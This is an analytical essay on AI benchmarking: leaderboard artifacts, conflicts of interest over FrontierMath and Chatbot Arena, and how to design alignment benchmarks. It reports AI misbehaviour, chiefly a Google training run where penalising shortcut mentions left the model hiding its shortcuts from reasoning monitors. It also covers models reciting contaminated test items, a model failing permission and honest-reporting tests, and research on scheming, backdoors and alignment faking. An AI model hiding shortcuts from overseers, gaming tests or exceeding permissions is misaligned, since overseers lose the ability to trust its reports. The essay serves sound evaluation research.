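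Hardt himself thinks that the defence fails for language models. ImageNot trained every network on the same data. Companies train language models on different collections of text, which outsiders can't inspect, and some of these contain much more material resembling a given test. Suppose Model P scores 70% and Model Q 65%, but only P was trained on questions similar to the test. If both were trained on such questions, Q might score 80% and P still about 70%. A researcher who relied on the published ranking would build on the wrong model.

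When researchers applied Hardt's remedy of equal practice to 61 language models, the models' rankings agreed much better across 24 benchmarks than they had for the models as released. But this measures a model's potential after further training, while customers use the model as released. Outsiders also can't always retrain a company's model.

When a leaderboard combines many tests into one ranking, adding other models can also change which of two models ranks higher. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average place on three tests. Model A beats Model B on the first two and loses on the third, so A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Somebody then adds two weak models that come last on the first two tests but finish between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth on that test and its average becomes 2, while B's stays at 1.67, so B now leads although neither model has changed.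 Hardt reports that adding weak models can reorder the leaders on popular leaderboards too.

### Whether evaluation has lost its power

Bommasani says an evaluation can be judged by whether it helps people understand existing models or by whether it changes research in the way its designer wanted. He argues that an evaluation's power to change research comes from adoption, and that designers rarely explain how they will get other people to use their tests.

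His standard is useful because it separates a benchmark's success from how accurately it measures, but several of the cases show that a benchmark can be widely adopted without meeting it. Researchers adopted VQA-CP but often raised their models' scores by reversing the usual answers, and developers adopted GPQA Diamond but not for research on supervising AI.

In 2022 Bommasani conjectured that the power of evaluation was waning compared with that of resources (money, computing and engineering support). Developers of language models seemed to be guided mainly by how much performance they could gain from more computing, and they didn't agree on what to test. He cites *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, which reports that 30 prominent models had results for only 17.9% of its main test scenarios. Only one dataset appeared in more than half of 32 papers that introduced language models.

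The lack of agreement has continued. Baack and colleagues found that 38.5% of the benchmarks in their 2025 sample appeared in only one model release, and very few, such as GPQA Diamond and AIME 2025, were widely used. These figures cover public announcements rather than research papers, so they aren't directly comparable with Bommasani's.

In other ways, benchmarks have become more powerful since 2022. Developers now spend large amounts of compute on training with rewards for right answers, startups have changed their plans to work on ARC, and OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. In these examples benchmarks influenced where resources went, whereas Bommasani had treated evaluation and resources as competing forces.

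Bommasani had also hoped that evaluation would give more people a say. Language models need few training examples for a new task, so tests for them should be cheaper to make. So far, companies seem to have gained more. In Baack and colleagues' sample, 43.9% of benchmark authors worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the shares were 49.3% and 33.0%, and among those that Western developers highlighted, industry's share was 64.5%. Bommasani was therefore probably right to worry about designers without a company's resources, even though benchmarks in general have not lost their power. However, the sample covers only one year's announcements, so part of the difference may come from companies promoting their own newest tests.

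## Who should design alignment benchmarks

An alignment benchmark tests whether a system pursues its developers' and users' aims honestly and within its permissions. If a mushroom society asks an AI agent to correct the spelling in one file of its records, a test might check whether the agent changed any other files and whether its account of its work matches the log of its actions. The designer has to decide what the agent may do, which lapses matter most and what score is good enough.

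These decisions now affect which products reach the public. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for keeping to its assigned task and permissions, and reports that she said the same of how it told users about its work. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing. OpenAI therefore ran the tests and set the standard for a product it wanted to sell.

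### Six kinds of designer

| Designer | Special knowledge | Access to models | Incentives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI laboratories | Training methods and early failures | Complete, and before release | Avoiding accidents, but also releasing products |
| Academics | Research methods from several fields | Usually the released product | Publications, citations and sometimes company funding |
| Independent evaluators | Experience with many companies' models | Whatever developers allow | A reputation for accuracy, but also continued access |
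| Government institutes | Public risks, including some secret ones | By agreement or law | Public safety, but also national politics |
| Companies selling tests | Large pools of paid experts | Through customers or the released product | Sales, often to the developers they rank |
| People affected | Local languages, risks and consequences | Usually the released product | Protection from harm, but little time or money |

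A laboratory knows things about its own tests that others don't. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on an earlier model, OpenAI revised it to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. A test that existed during training may have influenced the model, and only OpenAI could say when each test was built.

Stanford's HELM, an academic collection of tests, publishes its questions, the models' answers and the scoring. Scale AI, which sells data and testing to AI developers, keeps the questions behind its SEAL rankings secret. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues rate HELM higher for trust and SEAL higher for protection against contamination. They warn that a company that sells access or advice might shape its test to suit paying clients.

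Independent evaluators include the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of general ability, and Apollo Research, which has tested whether models scheme against their developers. Apollo could examine OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024 only because OpenAI let it. In 2025, government institutes from several countries jointly tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity risks. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) describes that exercise, as well as tests by people more directly affected by AI, such as Uhura, which the African research community Masakhane built to test truthfulness and scientific knowledge in African languages.

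### Early access or independence

The best argument for having AI laboratories test their own models is that they can prevent a bad release. A laboratory can test a model repeatedly during training, examine its internal workings and change it before anyone else uses it. None of the African benchmarking projects that Adan and colleagues studied documented access to unreleased versions or to the internals of commercial models, so their results came too late to affect a release. Access to internals is especially useful in alignment testing because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

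A laboratory that designs a test, sets the pass mark and profits from a pass has an obvious conflict of interest. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that a company will sometimes act against its immediate commercial interest, but outsiders can't infer from it whether other models passed because the tests were too easy.

Laboratories should therefore keep testing, but somebody else should choose at least some of the tests, run them before release and publish the results. These evaluators must not depend too heavily on the developer, and two disputes over ordinary benchmarks show how hard that is to arrange.

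### FrontierMath and its owner

In November 2024 Epoch AI, an independent research group, announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The next month OpenAI reported that its new model o3 had set a record on the benchmark. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, and Epoch did not fully explain the terms until January 2025.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems for the benchmark. It also had the solutions, though Epoch was preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions it would withhold from OpenAI. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

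Epoch needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only in time for the announcement of o3. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying for them, but many of them didn't know. Epoch accepted that it should have been more open with them.

In a discussion of the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch mentioned a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. One reader replied that Epoch should get this in writing. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately but said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on the withheld set.

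*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) goes too far in saying that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", since nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise. But a company can benefit from owning a test even without training on it. It can use the problems to choose between versions of a model, or to decide how long the model should reason, while its rivals can't. Withholding 50 solutions only partly prevents this, because OpenAI would still have the problems and could pay mathematicians to solve them.

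Epoch had approached several other potential funders before it partnered with OpenAI. Better disclosure would have let readers judge the result more fairly, but it wouldn't have given Epoch another funder.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena began at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors enter a prompt, compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Although it measures voters' preferences rather than alignment, it became so influential that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores, as Willison (2025) observed in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*.

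The Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. On the usual scale, if models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that A wins a vote is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model with a lead of 100 points should win 64% of the votes, and one with a lead of 17 points about 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested many unreleased versions of a model at once and published only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. The paper found no private tests by academic laboratories.

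Picking the best score is a problem because each rating depends partly on which votes happen to come in. If a developer submits 27 identical models and chance typically moves each rating by about 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average.

To test this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. One got 1,052 points and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly says that this difference was within the margin of error, but a developer who publishes only the best score takes advantage of that error.

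LMArena had a better reply about the size of the effect. New votes after a model's release gradually correct a lucky rating, and LMArena calculated an advantage of only about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues had estimated much larger gains, but their simulation's result depended on how much they assumed the versions would vary. Their paper is also inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

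Developers can also choose between versions that really differ. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. But the best model for Arena voters may not be the best for other purposes. Branford and Kraft report that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks.

Private tests also gave developers more of the prompts visitors wrote. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test made from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that a language model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the gain might not carry over to human voters.

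The two sides also disagreed about fairness. LMArena said it had published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as its system could handle. Singh and colleagues thought only some developers knew this. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since LMArena runs the Arena and several of Singh's colleagues worked at Cohere, which competes on it. LMArena said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models.

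LMArena promised to label some scores provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after a model's release. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. The case for their rules is even stronger in alignment testing. Without such rules, a developer could test 27 versions of a model for honesty and publish only the best result.

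### Authority over the test and over its resources

Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of power that both disputes involved. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, how to score it and how to interpret the results. Infrastructure authority is control of the computers, data, money and access to models that the test needs. The table gives their name for each combination of the two, with an example.

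| | Controls the resources | Lacks control of the resources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designs the test | Constrained independence: Sunbird AI's speech recognition tests in Uganda | Dependent innovation: Masakhane's Uhura, which used free credits from OpenAI |
| Doesn't design the test | Execution without design: the EU AI Office in the joint test of agents | Extractive collaboration: Kenya in the joint test of agents |

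Epoch AI controlled much of FrontierMath's design, but OpenAI funded the benchmark and owned the problems. An evaluator in this position may do excellent work and still be unable to share its test, repeat it or disclose who paid for it.

Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. African researchers had a high degree of independence in only two, and in both they controlled the design and the resources. When they controlled only the design, they had at most partial independence. This result is partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. The study also has a small sample and relies on public documents.

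In the joint test of agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the public reports don't record Kenya running any models. The automatic scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan researchers were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili, but they didn't control the scoring program.

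A shortage of money doesn't fully explain such arrangements. Canada, a rich country, also had no documented role in running models, though it may have preferred other work. In a separate medical study led from Barcelona, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans while researchers elsewhere designed the evaluation and analysed the results, even though the study needed only one consumer graphics card.

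Adan and colleagues recommend that every partner in a joint test have direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work and be free to publish separately. They also want access to last several years, since an evaluator who has to renew it after every project can't easily follow a model through its updates.

### Why companies try to influence tests

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, use an economic model to explain when a company would try to influence a test's design. They write the weight of question j in the final score as:

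ωⱼ = ωⱼ⁰ + λ × ℓᵢ × aᵢⱼ

Here ωⱼ⁰ is the weight without any influence, ℓᵢ is company i's effort to influence the designer, λ is how easily the designer gives way, and aᵢⱼ indicates whether the question favours the company. The company's profit is:

Πᵢ = R(sᵢ) − C − κ(ℓᵢ)

R(sᵢ) is what a company earns from its score, C is the cost of improving its model and preparing it for the test, and κ(ℓᵢ) is the cost of influencing the benchmark's designer. A company has more reason to pay for influence when a high score is worth more or when the designer is easier to sway.

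In this invented alignment test, Company X's model usually reports honestly on its work but often exceeds its permissions.

| | Honest reports | Staying within permissions | Score with equal weights | Score with weights of 60% and 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company X | 90 | 60 | 75 | 78 |
| Company Y | 70 | 85 | 77.5 | 76 |

If Company X persuades the designer to give honesty more weight, it takes the lead without improving its model. It could also take the lead by persuading the designer to drop some of the questions about permissions. Esposito and Zhang think influence over the choice of questions is the more common problem, and outsiders would find it harder to detect.

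Esposito and Zhang's formal argument is missing a step. In their equations, the weights affect how precise the scores are, but a company's score doesn't rise when the questions it does best on get more weight. An ordinary weighted average, as in the table, supplies that step. The conclusion then follows almost directly from the assumption that designers give in to pressure. The model can help predict where influence is most likely, but it can't show how common it is. FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena are evidence that companies had unusual access, but not that they changed which questions counted.

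Esposito and Zhang also argue that private companies will spend too little on good tests. A test benefits regulators, customers and the public, but its maker receives only a fraction of that value. Suppose better questions would cost $1 million and be worth $3 million to society. If the maker receives 20% of that value, it would earn only $600,000, so it wouldn't write them.

Good questions cost more as models improve, because fewer people can write questions that are hard for the best models. Esposito and Zhang support this with pay data from micro1, a company that recruits experts to train and evaluate AI. Experts working on the hardest quarter of tasks earned a pay premium about 28 percentage points higher than those on the easiest quarter. The data fit the argument, but micro1 benefits if people believe such experts are scarce.

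They propose publicly funded, independent institutes that keep their current questions secret but explain how they choose experts, write questions and retire old ones. Truong and colleagues also favour secret questions and a public design, and compare this to the SAT, the American college entrance test. NIST's face recognition tests come fairly close to this model, since NIST withholds the photographs but publishes its procedures and results.

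Keeping a benchmark's questions secret only helps if the developers of the tested models can't see them. FrontierMath's problems were mostly hidden from the public and from OpenAI's competitors, but not from OpenAI. An alignment benchmark therefore needs an owner that doesn't build the models being tested.

### Harm without a culprit

Even if every company behaved honestly, a few organisations could still decide what counts as progress, because they make the datasets that researchers use most. Branford and Kraft analyse this kind of concentration using the work of the philosopher Iris Marion Young. Young calls an injustice structural if it results from many people following normal and often well-meant practices.

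They argue that benchmarking harms people in four ways that Young described:

- **Exploitation:** many researchers work to raise scores, but large companies gain most of the commercial benefit.
- **Marginalisation:** researchers who can't afford to compete, or who study neglected languages, get little recognition.
- **Powerlessness:** skilled researchers can take part but can't change the terms, and the public has to accept scores it can't check.
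- **Cultural imperialism:** the values of a few Western institutions come to look like neutral standards.

Branford and Kraft call the injustice avoidable because the most powerful companies could change the system but continue to benefit from it. They want people with different interests to debate what tests should measure, and regulators to provide places where those people can challenge decisions. They don't think open voting is enough, because voters on sites such as Chatbot Arena do unpaid work for companies and have no say in the rules.

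The argument is weaker for benchmarks in general. Branford and Kraft write that many prominent benchmarks do nothing but mislead the public and exclude outsiders. Mathematics benchmarks are a counterexample, since researchers used them to develop models that now solve open problems. Wider participation also wouldn't make a badly designed test accurate.

The argument for consulting a wide range of people is stronger for alignment benchmarks than for mathematical ones. Mathematicians in Nairobi and San Francisco will agree on the answer to an equation, but people in the two cities may disagree about when an agent should ask permission or which kind of fraud matters most. A designer who consults only one group can measure its preferences perfectly and still build a poor test for everyone else. People affected by a system should therefore help decide what the test rewards, even if specialists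 write most of the tasks.

### Prizes and grants for designers

Funders can steer benchmark designers much as designers steer other researchers. In 2024, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that Hendrycks directs, announced SafeBench, a competition offering $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks. Entrants could submit tests of robustness, monitoring, alignment or uses of AI for safety.

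The three top prizes, of $50,000 each, went to Cybench, which tests how well models can hack; AgentDojo, which tests whether agents resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read; and BackdoorLLM, which tests attacks that plant hidden triggers in models. Poser, which tests methods for detecting models that only pretend to be aligned, won one of five $20,000 prizes. Most of the top prize money went to work on security, possibly because designers find it easier to check whether an attack succeeded than whether a model has the right aims.

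A prize can attract designers who have no connection to an AI company, and the funder pays only for finished work. But a prize doesn't give designers access to unreleased models, and they have to cover their own costs up front. It also encourages them to build what the judges will like, so the judges' idea of safety can become as influential as a popular leaderboard.

A grant pays for the work in advance and can put the resources under the evaluator's control. Sunbird AI paid for computing with a Hewlett Foundation grant, which is one reason Adan and colleagues rated its independence as high. But grants for single projects run out, and an alignment benchmark needs new tasks as models change. Funders could offer several years of support on the condition that no AI developer owns the questions or can delay publication of the results.

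## How to build alignment benchmarks, and when not to rely on one

A designer with secure funding and early access to models still has to decide what to test and how to score it. The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, which Dan Hendrycks drafted with Thomas Woodside, gives advice from a researcher whose own benchmarks, including MATH and ImageNet-C, became widely used. For *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) drew up 46 criteria for benchmark quality after reviewing the literature and interviewing more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. They scored 24 benchmarks from 0 to 15 on each criterion and found that quality varied widely. Most of the benchmarks neither reported statistical significance nor made their results easy to replicate.

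Reuel and colleagues scored benchmarks only on criteria that an outsider could verify and nearly everybody agreed on, such as whether the designers had published working code. They left out how easily developers could game a test, so a benchmark can score well on their checklist and still contain serious artifacts. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what tests measure, reviewing 210 safety benchmarks and comparing them with the way engineers manage risk.

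### Stating the property and what would count as cheating

Suppose the designer is testing whether the mushroom society's agent, which may edit only one file, stays within its permissions and reports honestly on its work. Before writing any tasks, she should list the ways an agent could pass without having these properties, since each one suggests something to check. The agent might change another file and restore it before the check, edit the log, or do nothing.

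Yu and colleagues found that only 34% of the benchmarks specified which risks they left out, and only 38% tied their definitions or measures to an established framework, regulation or standard. In 68%, the model gave one response to one prompt. Such a test can't detect an agent that exceeds its permissions on the twentieth step of a job.

Yu and colleagues also sorted the benchmarks by how well people already understood the risks.

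| What the benchmark looks for | Benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| Known failures, with triggers chosen in advance | 170 |
| New examples of expected kinds of failure | 33 |
| Problems documented elsewhere but neglected in safety testing, such as distribution shift | 5 |
| Failures nobody has foreseen | 2 |

The last number is less bad than it looks, because a designer can't easily write a fixed task and a scoring rule for a failure nobody has thought of. Open-ended searches are better for finding such failures. For example, testers can have language models write many new test questions, or let several agents interact and watch for surprises. A designer can then turn the failures they find into benchmark items.

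For a vague property such as honesty, the Center for AI Safety suggests collecting the phrases researchers use to explain it and checking how many of them a proposed test would cover. This takes little effort, but it captures only what researchers mean. Yu and colleagues would also ask the people a system affects, and would treat disagreement between groups about what is harmful as information rather than averaging it away.

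### Running trivial baselines

The Center for AI Safety tells designers to publish results for both a trivial method and a better one, and Reuel and colleagues ask for scores from random guessing and from people. In the earlier cases, programs that ignored the premise, the picture or the question exposed flaws that the designers could have found before publication.

An agent that does nothing never exceeds its permissions, and if it reports that it did nothing, it is also perfectly honest. The designer therefore needs to score the spelling too. She should also test the benchmark on an agent that asks for permission before every change, and on one that ends every report with "I may have made mistakes".

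AIR 2024, a safety benchmark that Yu and colleagues examined in detail, has an unusually thorough list of risks, drawn from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. But its main score is the share of risky requests a model refuses, so a program that refused everything would get 100%.

The Center for AI Safety also advises designers to remove the parts of a test that current systems have solved, so that scores start low. This is risky because selecting items by one model's mistakes, as designers did for Adversarial NLI and ImageNet-A, distorted comparisons between models. It is safer to look for situations that are hard for a reason the designer can explain, and to check how strongly the test's scores correlate with general capabilities before publishing it.

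Its advice to include many sources of variety is better. Ten thousand tasks that a program generates by changing the file names vary in only one way, and a developer could train an agent to handle that pattern. A few hundred tasks by different writers, with different software and different reasons for the agent to overstep, would be much harder to exploit.

### Setting the scoring rule

According to the Center for AI Safety, researchers are much more likely to use a benchmark that gives a single number. The center also says the test should be large enough to detect a 1% improvement, which usually takes at least a few thousand items. Whether 3,000 items are enough depends on how similar the models' mistakes are. Suppose two models each score about 90%. If one is right and the other wrong on 5% of the items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 0.4 points, and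 a one-point gap is probably real. If their mistakes are unrelated, the standard error is about 0.8 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

A single number is more dangerous in safety testing because some failures matter much more than others. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Engineers instead combine the severity of a failure with its likelihood. The invented test below has 50 routine edits and 50 tasks that involve deleting records.

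| | Routine edits | Deletions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of real requests | 99% | 1% |
| Harm from one failure | 1 | 1,000 |
| Agent A's failures on the test | 10 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Agent B's failures on the test | 0 of 50 | 10 of 50 |

Both agents score 90%. In 1,000 real requests, Agent A would fail about 198 times and Agent B only twice, but Agent B's two failures would do 2,000 units of harm, ten times as much as all of Agent A's. A designer who considered only how often the agents fail would still judge Agent B far safer. The designer can publish the expected harm as the headline number and list the failure rates beneath it. Within each task, a false report should score lower than an admission of uncertainty, for the same reason that a wrong answer should score lower than a blank.

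The figures are hard to find. Companies rarely share how often users make each kind of request, and the harm scale is a value judgement. Yu and colleagues estimated a medium-sized platform's liability at around $10,000 a year, but that figure depends on their assumptions about the severity of failures.

Even a perfect score leaves some risk. If an agent has a probability p of failing each task, it passes n independent tasks with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so an agent that passes 3,000 tasks in a row could still have a failure rate of 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million jobs. Yu and colleagues found that 94% of the benchmarks acknowledged uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer. They propose treating the measured failure rate as a lower bound and multiplying it by a safety margin, as engineers do. This doesn't help if the measured rate is zero, so designers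 should also publish the upper limit on the failure rate.

### Scoring what the agent does, not how it sounds

Counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions a shortcut can be risky when those mentions affect training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning too.

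Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of the run, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A benchmark that counted mentions of shortcuts would have shown a large improvement even though the model was getting worse.

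This was one small run, and Google did not release the model. But in a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, the number of mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The designer of the mushroom test should therefore score which files the agent changed and whether its report matches the log. She can still read the reasoning for clues, as long as developers don't train on what she finds.

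### Hiding items

Secret items are harder to train on, but outsiders can't check what they measure. Designers who publish their items have weaker protections, such as encrypting the files or adding a unique string of characters so that developers can filter the items out of their training data.

Dave and colleagues studied secrecy by simulating a market for AI. Six companies, 51 groups of customers, four kinds of funder, a regulator, the media and a benchmark designer interacted over 40 monthly rounds. Each company's model had six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. A benchmark score was a weighted sum of these abilities plus some noise. Customers' satisfaction was also a weighted sum, with weights that reflected their needs. The companies, funders and regulator were run by language models in some runs and by fixed rules in others.

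The study compared a market in which all 13 benchmarks were public with one in which all were private. For each benchmark, it measured the gap between a model's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best matched the test. In the runs with language models, keeping the benchmarks private narrowed the gap on ten of them and widened it on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

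The gap widened because scores on the private items depended on a slightly different mix of abilities. In the simulation, knowledge has 65% of the weight in the clinical test. If reasoning has the other 35%, a model that scores 50 for knowledge and 80 for reasoning gets a public score of 0.65 × 50 + 0.35 × 80 = 60.5. If the private items give knowledge only 45% of the weight, the model scores 66.5 on them, although its abilities and its users' satisfaction are unchanged.

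Secrecy alone had no such effect. When the private items had the same weights as the public ones, the results showed no consistent pattern. In the runs with fixed rules, 93% to 96% of the change in the gap came from the new weights and hardly any from companies changing their research. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about how secrecy steers developers. It also can't show how well secrecy prevents memorisation, because the change in weights represents contamination combined with several other differences.

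Dave and colleagues chose the benchmarks' weights themselves, and their results depend on such choices. The clinical and legal gaps never widened in rule-based runs with a different set of opening benchmarks. Counting only customers who care most about safety reversed the result for four of the 13 benchmarks. The researchers rightly present their findings as hypotheses to test on real leaderboards.

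Benchmark designers should check that hidden and public tasks measure the same property. The hidden tasks can still differ in kind from the public ones, as ARC Prize concluded they should, because a designer can change the situation without changing the property. If the public tasks involve correcting files, the hidden ones could involve booking rooms or paying invoices, as long as success still depends on staying within permissions.

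### Weighting items

Most benchmarks give every item the same weight. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) asks what weights a designer should choose if developers will respond to them. It uses a principal–agent model, which economists developed to study how an employer should reward work it can't observe directly. In the model, the designer announces the weights, and a developer then decides how much effort to spend on each item.

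With a single item, the reasoning is short. Let v be the item's weight. Effort a raises performance by k × a and costs the company ½ca². The result also varies by chance, with variance s, and the company dislikes risk to a degree r. It chooses a to maximise:

v × k × a − ½ca² − ½rsv²

The best choice is a = vk/c, which raises performance by v × x, where x = k²/c. Haupt and colleagues call x improvability. It is high if effort is effective and cheap. If society values each unit of improvement at w, the designer wants to maximise the social value minus the costs of effort and risk:

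wxv − ½xv² − ½rsv²

The best weight is therefore:

v = xw / (x + rs)

If chance doesn't affect the result, an item's weight equals its social value. The weight shrinks as chance variation in the result grows relative to the item's improvability. The full model uses matrices to allow for items that improve together. The table applies the simple formula to invented figures, with r = 1.

| | Social value | Improvability | Variance | Best weight |
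| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staying within permissions | 10 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Reporting honestly | 10 | 4 | 12 | 2.5 |
| Not sabotaging its overseers | 10 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |
| Correct spelling | 2 | 8 | 2 | 1.6 |

Sabotage gets only slightly more weight than spelling because companies can do little about it. This makes sense if the designer only wants to direct effort towards what current methods can improve. It would be a bad rule for deciding whether to release an AI model, since sabotage is just as harmful even if it is hard to prevent. It could also discourage research on the hardest problems. The weighting model treats improvability as fixed, but GSM8K and MATH deliberately used problems that existing methods handled badly, and researchers found better methods. For honesty, where the problem is variance, the designer could keep the weight and add more items of the same kind to make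 the result more reliable.

Haupt and colleagues then estimated the three quantities for items from several popular tests, including MMLU. They based social value on a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they wanted AI to do or help with. They estimated improvability from 4-billion-parameter models with different amounts of training, and variance from repeated training runs of a 410-million-parameter model.

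In the analysis of automation, only about 6% of the links between items and work activities involved activities for which workers welcomed both automation and assistance. For every mathematics item, there was a general-knowledge item at least as valuable on both of these measures and better on one. For half the items, training on example answers was the cheapest way to improve performance, which suggests that weighting items equally may push companies towards that method. HellaSwag, whose wrong answers were designed to fool weak models, was about three times as noisy as MMLU after an adjustment for difficulty.

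The result for mathematics shows how much the method depends on whose preferences it counts. Workers may not want help with algebra, but training on mathematics led to models that solve open research problems. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that their measure omits long-run innovation, safety, and the interests of everyone except workers. The models they tested are also tiny by current standards, and they used a language model to match each item to the work activities it resembled. They don't calculate recommended weights, so for now their method is more useful for finding doubtful items than for setting a final score.

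### Planning revision and retirement

The Center for AI Safety advises against updating benchmarks often, because researchers need to compare results over time, while Yu and colleagues want designers to keep revising safety tests as new problems appear. Numbered versions can serve both purposes. Reuel and colleagues recommend marking small corrections clearly and releasing a new version for major changes. If the designer runs several models on both the old and new versions, readers can tell how much of a change in score comes from the revision to the test.

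SWE-bench Verified shows why a designer should also plan for a benchmark's retirement. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, asks models to fix real problems in 12 open-source Python projects. A fix passes if the updated software passes automatic tests that the model can't see. Some of these tests rejected good fixes, so OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Scores on it became standard in model announcements.

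Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting the score. The record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It chose 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned.

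OpenAI examined only problems that models found hard, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. If a model can't reasonably be expected to solve those, it can hardly score above 84% honestly, and the record was already close to that.

Contamination let models score higher without programming better. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on knowledge of the software's later release notes. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions word for word. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

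OpenAI deserves credit for criticising its own test, though it waited until progress had slowed. Designers could announce at the start when they will retire a benchmark, for example when the leading models are practically tied, when models can recite the items, or when most of the remaining failures turn out to be faults in the test. The audits that reveal these problems cost money, so they belong in the original budget.

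OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but called it "not perfect" because it had found some contamination there too. It also praised tests with privately written tasks and trained human graders. The Center for AI Safety discourages human grading because it is expensive and because needing it suggests that the designer hasn't defined good performance clearly. That is sound advice for a test that hundreds of university groups should be able to run. When a test is used for only a few release decisions a year, the cost matters less than avoiding the errors of an automatic test, which can reject good answers and accept bad ones.

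### Whether alignment needs more benchmarks

Duan (2022), in *Race to the Top*, argued that benchmarks for AI safety were rare and that making more should be a high priority. These benchmarks would show which research was working, give regulators and auditors something to measure, and reward researchers for working on safety. She thought the reward might be especially valuable in China, because a technical contest can cross borders more easily than a political agreement. She doubted that companies would supply enough good tests, since a company has little reason to publish one that makes its models look bad.

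Yu and colleagues' review of 210 benchmarks suggests that the number of benchmarks is no longer the main problem. Duan anticipated many of the flaws they found. She warned that a crude honesty test might select models that are good at hiding dishonesty, and advised designers to avoid putting the word "safety" in a benchmark's name. But she was too optimistic in expecting that critics could easily expose bad benchmarks, which would therefore do little lasting damage. Critics took about three years to expose the artifacts in SNLI, and companies reported SWE-bench Verified scores for a year and a half.

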